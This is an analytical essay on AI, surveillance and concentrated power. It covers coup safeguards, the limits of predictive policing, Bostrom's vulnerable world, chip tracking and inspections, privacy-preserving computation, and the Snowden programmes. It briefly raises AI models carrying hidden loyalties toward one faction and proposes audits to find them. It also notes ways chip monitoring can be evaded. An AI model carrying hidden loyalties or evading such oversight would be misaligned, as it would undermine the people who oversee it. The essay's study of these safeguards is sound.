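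Forethought mainly proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several human officers, or need several approvals, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Militaries should also use AI from several independent developers. Hiring several contractors would not be enough if they all relied on the same company's model, because any hidden loyalty in that model could spread to everything they built.

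Within AI companies, independent auditors would search models and their training data for hidden loyalties, and security rules would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Companies would share their strongest systems with legislators and oversight bodies, so that no small group had sole use of them. A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that some people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that safeguards could prevent many such opportunities.

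The 2025 report also treated supply contracts as a partial safeguard, since a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service on its own. Forethought's later policy article, written after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, expresses more doubt about this safeguard. Contracts often forbid the company to keep any data, so it may never find out how officials use its model. The article instead proposes using the defence and intelligence bills that the US Congress has to pass every year. These could require agencies to log all their use of AI, send automatic warnings to a court or congressional committee, and let whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress.

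Such logs would make it possible to monitor the people giving the orders. The article also recommends better privacy tools for citizens who organise against them, but acknowledges that the same tools could hide a conspiracy.

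## The view that prediction errors and human labour limit surveillance

Sceptics doubt that a surveillance system can pick out the right people, an assumption shared by the writers who fear permanent rule and those who fear a small group. The sceptics think a government could record everything its citizens say and still arrest mostly harmless people, miss its most dangerous opponents, and lack the officers to tell them apart. Anastasopoulos and Lian make this case most fully. They accept that AI helps a government track people it already suspects and scares many others into silence, but they deny that it can reliably predict who will rebel.

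### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Software that predicts behaviour typically gives each person a score, and officials have to decide how high a score must be before the police act on it. If they lower this threshold, the police miss fewer opponents but act against more harmless people, and raising it has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but officials still face the dilemma as long as some harmless people score higher than some opponents.

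The two authors expect governments to alternate between tighter and looser controls. Officials tighten controls around a sensitive date, wrongly flagged people get angry, and the leadership loosens the controls again, which gives real opponents more room to act. As evidence that China struggles with this choice, they point to a March 2022 rule that makes large platforms register the details of any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion. This evidence is indirect at best, because the rule concerns algorithms that affect which posts people see, not the police risk scores that affect whom officers visit.

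A government could have a person check every alert before anyone acts on it. That would prevent some mistakes, but the alerts would pile up, and the government would lose much of the speed that made the software attractive.

### Ten targets among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of the threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. On average it finds 9.9 of the ten threats, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocents.

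The system's *recall*, the share of real cases it finds, is 99 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are right, is about 0.1 per cent, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Precision is this low because the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the trait being searched for, is only one in 100,000. Accuracy is a poor measure at such a base rate, because a system that never flagged anyone would still classify 99.999 per cent of the population correctly.

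Better software might lower the error rate on which this result depends, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. For half of the flagged people to be real threats, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than in the example. A system could do this only if the available data contain signs that distinguish the ten real threats from everyone else.

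The base rate also depends on whom the government is looking for. If 300,000 of the million people dislike the government, an equally accurate system finds 297,000 of them and wrongly adds 7,000 others, so almost 98 per cent of its list is right. The base-rate objection therefore does not apply to the list Amodei fears, which would name everyone who disagrees with the government. But a ruler can hardly jail 300,000 people out of a million. If he wants to identify the few who will organise a revolt, the objection applies again because such people are rare.

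### Checking the flagged people again

One reply is to check the flagged people again. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it clears 99 per cent of the innocent people still flagged. A third check that meets the same conditions does the same for the innocent people who remain.

| Still flagged after | Real threats | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
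| First check | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| Second check | 9.8 | about 100 |
| Third check | 9.7 | about 1 |

After three checks, about nine in ten flagged people are real threats, and the government has lost almost no targets. The extra work is modest because the second check covers about 10,000 people and the third about 110.

However, the two checks' errors may not be independent. They are independent only if an innocent person wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than other innocent people to be wrongly flagged by the second. For example, a student writing a thesis on protest movements may read banned books, message activists and visit the places where they meet. If one model flags her based on her records, another model using the same records will probably flag her too, because the misleading signs are in the records.

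If half of the 10,000 innocent people look dangerous in this way to every model applied to the data, the second check clears nearly all of the other 5,000 and leaves about 5,050 people on the list. The third leaves about 5,000, and further checks on the same data can't reduce the number below that. Even if only one error in a hundred were shared, 100 innocent people would stay on the list however often the police repeated the check.

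Models trained on the same examples can also share errors. If the police used to arrest people from one region on weak evidence, two models trained on the arrest files may both treat that region as a sign of danger. New arrests there then seem to confirm the pattern. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that such feedback loops are likely to be much worse under authoritarian rule, where few people can openly criticise the results.

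A check on new evidence, such as an interview or a search of the person's home, would be closer to independent. If each interview took an officer one day, interviewing the 10,000 people would take 50 officers 200 working days. A country of 100 million people would need about 5,000 officers, which a large police state could employ. But an officer who knows that the software flagged someone may hesitate to disagree with it. He may be punished if he clears a man who later leads a riot, but he risks nothing by keeping a harmless man on the list. The government would also have to repeat the process as people changed their minds.

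### Known suspects and everyone else

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at confirming who somebody is when the state already has a suspect, but bad at screening millions of people to decide which of them are risky. They treat these as separate tasks, though people often lump them together as AI surveillance.

In 2019, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin during a one-man demonstration. He had already protested, so the system only had to match a face to a name, and officers could check the match against his documents. Officers have no similar way to check a prediction of who will protest next year. If they detain the people a system flags, they may never learn which of them would have stayed at home, so they cannot easily correct the system's mistakes.

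This distinction weakens the argument that surveillance could make a regime's rule permanent, which depends on the state finding opponents before they organise. But police can also search a group that is larger than one suspect and much smaller than the whole population. Suppose they know one organiser, who is in regular contact with 200 people, ten of whom are helping him. A 99 per cent accurate system would find about ten helpers and wrongly flag about two other people. The police in Midlothian narrowed their search in a similar way, starting with 19 phones near the credit union instead of every phone in Virginia.

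A coup plotter would also search a small group. If ten out of 50 key officials would refuse an illegal order, even a 90 per cent accurate model would find nine of them and wrongly flag four others. The plotter could transfer all 13. The rarity of dissent in the general population therefore does little to protect a democracy from this kind of purge.

### What fear hides from a ruler

Rulers had trouble finding out what their subjects thought long before surveillance could be automated. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that a dictator cannot tell whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing, and when Greek cities that held music contests sent him every available prize, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues more broadly that the more people fear a ruler, the less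 they tell him, so a more powerful dictator has more reason to feel insecure.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* In their model, a popular ruler always receives public displays of support. An unpopular one may receive them too, and repression makes this more likely. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he is popular, and then sees a cheering crowd. If unpopular rulers get such crowds only one time in ten, the chance that he is popular rises to 87 per cent. If repression means they get them nine times in ten, it rises only to 43 per cent.

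The second ruler can either call out the security forces, which is costly and may be unnecessary, or trust the cheers and risk losing power. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader of Romania, expected support when he addressed a crowd in Bucharest in late 1989, but people jeered him, and he was executed four days later.

The model does not fully support the sceptics, however. It treats mobilisation as cheaper in a more repressive state, where the security forces are already on the payroll. Very repressive rulers therefore mobilise them whether or not the threat is real, and survive. Moderately repressive rulers are the ones caught unprepared, because they gamble that their support is genuine. Gehlbach and colleagues also find that a ruler can ease the problem by holding elections that he partly controls, because a win is believable enough to discourage challengers. These results follow from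 the model's assumptions, and the paper does not test them against data on real governments.

*Preference falsification* is the economist Timur Kuran's term for expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike a government hide this while the opposition looks weak, so a small rise in the opposition's apparent size can lead many of them to oppose the government openly. Even revolutionaries misjudge when a revolution will come. Kuran recalled in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion that Lenin told an audience weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917 that he would never live to see one.

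An example with ten people shows how this can happen. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person protests, nobody joins, and the government looks secure. But if the second person becomes slightly angrier and is willing to join a single protester, the third will then join those two, the fourth will join those three, and so on until all ten are protesting.

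AI could give a ruler better information than a cheering crowd does, because he could also read private messages. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that people in a repressive country censor themselves in private too, even with old acquaintances. If so, recording more conversations would add little. But people may find it harder to disguise what they search for, what they buy and where they go, and they leave those traces without confiding in anyone. Such data might reveal that many people are unhappy. Predicting a revolt would be harder, since in the example whether people revolted depended on a small change in one person, who may not have noticed it herself.

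### How citizens and officials distort the data

Fear also limits the examples from which AI can learn. A model that censors posts needs examples of political criticism to learn to recognise it, but people under heavy repression write less of it. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang's experiment used a dataset on Chinese censorship, and according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger during crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and more data did not easily fix it.

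This is the most direct evidence the sceptics have, because it comes from measuring a model's performance. But it concerns censorship, and a model that misjudges posts may still be good at tracing who met whom. The finding also dates from 2023 or earlier. Newer language models learn from text written in many countries and may work out an unfamiliar euphemism from its context. But Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data will not solve the problem.

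Citizens also deliberately change their behaviour to evade surveillance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how people keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists painted their faces to confuse recognition software. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The French tax on doors and windows had the same weakness, because people could lower their bill by building houses with fewer of them.

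An organiser who leaves his phone at home and speaks in code to avoid surveillance is harder to find, but he also finds it harder to recruit strangers or gather a crowd quickly. Surveillance could therefore keep his movement small even if it never identifies him.

Officials have reasons to distort the information that reaches leaders. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos* that regional officials in China want to report stability to Beijing, so they play down signs of unrest that AI systems detect. These distorted records then become training data for new systems. When leaders demand vigilance instead, the same officials may exaggerate threats to show loyalty. Companies that sell surveillance software can add to the problem by overstating its reliability. A central government with direct access to cameras and phone data could bypass some of these officials, but it would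 still need local people to tell it whether an alert was right.

### Whether a ruler would care about innocent victims

Ten thousand false alarms would matter less to a ruler who, like Stalin or Mao, does not mind punishing innocent people. Such a ruler might imprison everyone who was flagged to make sure of catching the ten who are dangerous.

Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that false alarms create opponents. Anastasopoulos gave Gultasli the example of a system that finds 100 real threats and wrongly flags 100,000 other people, some of whom become threats because of how the government treats them. He argues that authoritarian rule depends on people believing that the government will leave them alone if they obey. That belief weakens when obedient people are jailed or lose their freedom to travel.

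Almost everyone on the list in the example of a million people is innocent, but staying loyal still greatly reduces a person's risk, because a loyal citizen has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged and a real opponent has a 99 per cent chance. If the system runs every month with independent errors, a loyal citizen's chance of being flagged at least once in a year rises to about 11 per cent, and many more people would have a grievance. If the errors are correlated from month to month, the same people are flagged repeatedly while most of the population is left alone. Anastasopoulos says that predictive systems tend to work worst for minorities and people with unusual circumstances. These groups may have strong reasons to resist but too little power to threaten the government.

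The backlash also depends on what happens to flagged people. An arrest is obvious to the person and his family, but someone who is denied a promotion may never find out why. To limit the backlash, a ruler could arrest people only in the strongest cases and use milder, less visible measures against the others who are flagged.

Anastasopoulos and Lian support their answer mainly with China's Covid controls, but anger at those controls came largely from lockdowns of whole cities, so it is hard to tell how much of it prediction errors caused. They also concede that Iran's government survived an uprising in 2026 through extreme violence, and Anastasopoulos accepts that AI strengthens control in the short run. A slow backlash would offer some reassurance about the risk of centuries of entrenched rule, but much less about the risk of a coup that takes a week.

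### The people a government still needs

A correct alert has no effect until someone acts on it. According to the summary on the Journal of Democracy's *Subject* page for AI, Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026) argues that autocrats still rely on coercion and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Collecting information can also depend on people. The political scientist Minxin Pei stresses how much Chinese surveillance relies on human informants.

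*Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, in the same issue of the journal, raises the opposite worry, that autocrats will use AI surveillance to find and remove officials who leak, delay or refuse to cooperate. Such officials have long protected democracy. Both articles could be right, because a ruler who removes reluctant officials early still needs willing replacements.

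## The view that preventing catastrophe requires more monitoring

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the possibility that civilisation might not survive without a government able to watch everyone. People who fear AI surveillance and people who doubt that it works mostly agree that such a government would be dangerous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck more than careful policy.

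Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found an easy method using a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries after a few cities were destroyed, and enforced a ban on them with paid informers, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

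### What would make the world vulnerable

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines this condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

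Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and mass surveillance would help with only some of them.

| Type | How devastation happens | Example | What watching the population would do |
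|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Could stop an attack during preparation |
| 2a | Powerful states have a strong incentive to use a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Unclear, and it could make wars more likely |
| 2b | Many people gain from acts that each do slight harm | Much worse global warming | Often unnecessary, because states can punish polluters afterwards |
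| 0 | A useful technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little, because nobody intends any harm |

Some dangers are easy to overlook. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing

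A vulnerable world could try to restrict technology, change people's motives, police them much more effectively, or set up strong global governance. Bostrom thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but expects this mainly to give the world more time.

Changing motives would not help much with Type 1. Suppose 100,000 people want to destroy civilisation, and the number needed to succeed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 50,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between 50,000 and 100,000, a probability of about 6 per cent. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the group would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

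The remaining options are policing and global governance. To show what very intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag hangs around the neck and has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for signs of abuse.

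Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. That would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, and he does not estimate what the tags, data centres and officers would cost. He adds that savings on crime might cover the expense.

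Bostrom also thinks governments might need to build the surveillance system before anyone knows which threat it will be needed for. A reliable system would take years to build, whereas a scientist could publish a dangerous result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on.

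He also concedes that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and that people who knew everything was on record might become timid and conventional. He adds that a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Caplan likewise estimates that the risk of lasting totalitarianism is highest in a world with only one country.

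### From a dangerous technology to a watched population

Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason for more surveillance and does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, at one point treats his proposal as a universal remedy. After a commenter objected, its author conceded that this was sloppy. Even as one reason among others, the hypothesis supports watching everyone only if several conditions hold.

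The case for monitoring everyone holds only if a few people can cause devastation, the materials they need are too common to control, and no defence will arrive in time. Real nuclear weapons fail the second condition, because inspectors can watch uranium and plutonium and leave most people alone. Biology might also allow such targeted monitoring. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine, and that some laboratories could run background checks on staff. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers, perhaps temporarily. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to locate the dangerous ones. A good map would let governments monitor fewer activities, but it could also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

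If all three conditions did hold, surveillance would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. A system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss about 80, and in the worst cases one would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The system would also have to cover every country. Bostrom compares a state that refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

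False alarms would matter less than in the search for future rebels, because an officer could check what someone was doing at that moment. The problem would return if governments tried to predict attacks. Bostrom imagines governments locking up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of destroying a city, and thinks that after a few attacks the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

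The surveillance system could itself create a vulnerability. In a note, Bostrom considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power, but refrain only because they fear revolt and economic collapse. An AI police force and robot workers could remove both fears. But he argues that such rulers would also have less reason to kill, because the police could already keep them in power and automation would make it easier to feed everyone. This argument does not apply to rulers who kill for ideological reasons.

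### Watching chips instead of people

Governments are now developing this kind of monitoring for AI. Bostrom worries that competing AI developers might release a system before it is safe because they fear that a rival will release one first. Relatively few organisations can compete in this way, because training the strongest models requires thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. *Compute monitoring* means tracking these chips and data centres to check that their owners follow the rules.

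A *chip registry* records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes combining a registry with inspections of declared data centres. Only a few factories make the chips, so an authority could register them there and track them until they are retired. According to the paper, this would be more effective than searching for hidden data centres, but governments would probably resist giving foreign inspectors access.

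Location verification can test whether a chip is at its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip was not in mainland China, provided the reply came from that chip. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays.

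Customer checks address a different problem, which is that a developer can rent chips instead of buying them. The rental company would have to find out who the customer is, who owns it, and how much computing power it uses. A high threshold for computing power would exempt students and small businesses. However, a large customer could stay below the threshold by splitting its order among several providers, so the providers or a regulator would need a way to add up the parts.

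Inspectors could then check what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site checks at declared facilities. Inspectors would measure electricity, heat and network traffic to detect forbidden training. If they still could not tell whether any was taking place, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

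| Measure | What it reveals | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Manufacturers, resellers and data-centre owners |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is now | Data-centre owners |
| Customer checks | Who rents computing power and how much | Companies, universities and, with a low threshold, individuals |
| Outside measurements | Electricity use, heat and network traffic | Data-centre operators |
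| Inspection of the computing itself | Code, models and possibly conversations | Developers and the people who use their models |

The last measure is most like ordinary surveillance, because the data centre used to train a model may also store millions of people's conversations with it. The other measures reveal much less about private individuals.

Wrongly flagging the innocent is also less of a problem when monitoring facilities than when monitoring people. Suppose 5,000 data centres are large enough to matter and ten break the rules. A 99 per cent accurate check finds about ten offenders and wrongly flags about 50 other sites, compared with 10,000 innocent people in the example of a million people. Inspectors could visit all 60 sites. An innocent operator might lose time or trade secrets, but nobody would go to prison because of a prediction.

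This advantage lasts only while dangerous AI requires large facilities. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model on far fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch smaller sites and eventually, perhaps, computers in people's homes. Compute monitoring would then require mass surveillance like the panopticon's. It also does little to control a model that people have already copied.

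Monitors could gain a lot of power without looking at any private person's data. An authority that can order chips switched off can influence who builds advanced AI. Forethought's worry about exclusive access applies here, because rules meant to prevent a catastrophe could leave the strongest systems with a few approved companies and the government that approves them.

### American rules in late 2026

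The United States has begun to build parts of this system, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Its new measures cover where chips are and who rents them, but not whether the models trained on them are safe.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator may also need a licence to start using its existing chips for this purpose. Operators therefore have a reason to check where their customers are based. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to the chips directly.

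The proposed Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to help trace exported chips and report suspected diversion. The May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and accepts other methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection, and wants random visits like those that nuclear inspectors make. This objection does not depend on legal expertise, which Rehman does not claim to have. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposes adding such measures to the annual defence bill because they could harm the American chip industry.

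In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the act in that bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed it.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, acted before Congress did. On 30 November it announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical checks. However, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found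 no stated penalty for companies that refuse.

The US Senate has also passed a bill that relies on whistleblowers to expose chip smuggling. They could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This would not require continuously collecting data about anyone.

### Whether governments would reuse these powers

The main objection to such monitoring is that governments reuse it for other purposes, as the German occupiers did with Dutch population records. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and still be there when less scrupulous people took office.

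Chip tracking has already gained a second use on a small scale, as records of where equipment is also help control who may use it. Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling, but eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* says one of the main reasons for requiring it is to enforce the new rules on remote access.

Bostrom answers that a careful surveillance project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. He also thinks some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to prevent mass destruction. The first answer assumes that the careful project would satisfy governments. Bostrom notes that even a system that worked as intended might inspire other systems that lack its safeguards.

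Supporters of compute monitoring have a simpler reply, which is to collect less data. A government could not identify dissidents from a list of chip serial numbers, but it could from recordings made by devices worn around everyone's neck. Customer records pose an intermediate risk because they might show that a newspaper or an opposition party was renting computing power.

### Answering one question without revealing the rest

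Some researchers think technology can separate the information a monitor needs from everything else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *structured transparency* for systems that enforce rules about who may learn what, when, and for what use. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can indicate whether a bag contains explosives without revealing its other contents.

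Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. Someone who receives a copy of data can usually do whatever they like with it. Useful facts come bundled with irrelevant ones, as when a driver's licence reveals a home address to someone who only needs to check an age. An overseer who prevents misuse may need to see all the data, and then someone has to supervise the overseer.

Cryptography can reduce these problems. In *secure multi-party computation*, several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. Suppose three cloud companies rent 300, 200 and 400 chips to the same customer, and a regulator may learn only the total. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three separate computers:

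| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 520 | −410 | 190 | 300 |
| Second company | −150 | 600 | −250 | 200 |
| Third company | 90 | 35 | 275 | 400 |
| Total | 460 | 225 | 215 | 900 |

Each computer reports only its column total, and the regulator adds the three totals to get 900. If the legal threshold is 800, the regulator knows to investigate a customer whom no single company would have noticed. The companies' own figures stay hidden unless the operators of the three computers conspire to combine the parts.

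Structured transparency has five components, and the example needs all of them. *Input privacy* hides each company's figure from the computers. *Output privacy* means nobody can work backwards from the answer to a company's figure, which fails here if two companies pool their figures and subtract them from 900. *Input verification* checks that the companies entered true numbers, and *output verification* checks that the computers added them correctly. *Flow governance* determines who can change the rules, for example by lowering the threshold.

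Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper, is cautiously optimistic about privacy on these grounds. He argues that privacy from neighbours and family has mostly improved since people shared one-room houses, but privacy from governments and companies has declined. He blames part of the decline on "lumpy" information, because an institution that needs one fact often has to collect many others with it. Police looking for someone who robbed banks in several towns might demand every phone record from each town. With secure computation, they could receive only the numbers that appeared in every town's records. The older method exposed 19 people in the Midlothian case, when Google handed over their location records.

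Researchers in Estonia have already used the technique to study whether students who work are less likely to graduate, combining education and tax records without seeing either set. But the technique is still slow and expensive for most purposes, and Garfinkel expects AI to keep harming privacy from institutions in the near term.

These tools also do not ensure that the question is a good one. A government could use them to obtain the names of its critics and nothing else. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of a surveillance system. This protects people only if a ruler cannot appoint or threaten all of those bodies.

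### Brin's proposal that citizens watch the state

The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed a less technical solution in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He describes two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police receive the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any public camera, including those in police headquarters, so people can see how officers treat prisoners and what the camera operators are watching. Brin calls this *reciprocal transparency*. He argues that the powerful will obtain cameras even if the law forbids it, so a ban would mainly stop everyone else from using them.

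The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information does not give people equal power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search for him in official databases and arrest him, while the driver gains little by learning the officer's name. Reciprocal transparency might work better for organised groups, since a newspaper or a legislature can use what it sees to embarrass or remove an official.

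Brin's proposal also gives up the privacy that structured transparency tries to protect. If anyone can look through a street camera, so can a violent former husband or a mob looking for a victim. Applying the proposal only to officials would avoid this. Forethought's proposed logs of government AI use are one way to do that, and a compute-monitoring agency could publish a record of every inspection it made and every customer file it opened. Outsiders would need their own AI to search such records for abuse, and they would miss anything the agency managed to leave out.

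## What the United States and Britain are known to collect

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied and given to journalists. Governments had previously told the public almost nothing about the programmes described in them. American and British officials later confirmed much of what the newspapers reported. Other details still depend on leaked slides, in which staff explained or promoted their work to colleagues and sometimes simplified it.

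### What Snowden disclosed

The first story, in The Guardian on 5 June, was about American phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent executive-branch agency whose members could read classified files, then investigated the programme. Medine (2014), the Board's chairman, testified to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that certain phone companies had to send the NSA nearly all their call records every day. These metadata records showed the two numbers, the time and the length of each call. The NSA began collecting them on the president's authority in late 2001, and from 2006 it had the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret.

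Before an analyst could search the records, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that a number, the "seed", was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop). If each phone had 50 contacts that no other phone shared, a single seed would lead to 50 numbers at the first hop, 2,500 at the second and 125,000 at the third. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, which on the same assumption would bring in about 38 million numbers. Real contacts overlap, so the actual total was probably lower. Distant hops can also link strangers, since two people who phone the same pizza shop are two hops apart.

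The Guardian and The Washington Post then reported on PRISM, through which the NSA obtains emails, chats and files from internet companies. A leaked slide named nine providers, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, and described collection directly from their servers. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access, and the Board's later description broadly supports them. According to the Board, the government sends a provider a *selector*, such as an email address, and the provider has to hand over the messages sent to and from it.

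*Upstream* collection takes messages from the cables and switches that carry traffic between networks. The companies that run this equipment must help the NSA filter the traffic for messages that contain its selectors, which means scanning far more than the NSA keeps. According to a declassified court opinion from 2011, the NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications a year, about 91 per cent from internet providers and the rest from Upstream.

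According to documents that The Guardian published in June 2013, GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, ran a programme called Tempora that copied traffic from fibre-optic cables where they came ashore in Britain. GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 of them at once. Software discarded bulky material of little interest, such as film downloads, then stored the content of the rest for three days and its metadata for 30. Analysts could search this store using about 40,000 selectors (search terms) that GCHQ had chosen and 31,000 from the NSA.

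The British government has never confirmed Tempora by name, but in 2015 the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies confirmed that GCHQ intercepts communications in bulk. The committee said GCHQ could reach only a small share of the cables that make up the internet, and its staff read only a tiny fraction of what it collected. Later that year the government admitted that its agencies had been collecting British phone records in bulk. They kept the records for 12 months, compared with five years in the United States.

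| Programme | What official sources confirm | What rests mainly on leaked documents |
|---|---|---|
| US phone metadata | Daily bulk collection, seeds and three hops | Little of importance |
| PRISM | Providers must hand over the messages of chosen accounts | The list of nine companies and when each joined |
| Upstream | Backbone operators must help filter traffic | Which companies and cables take part |
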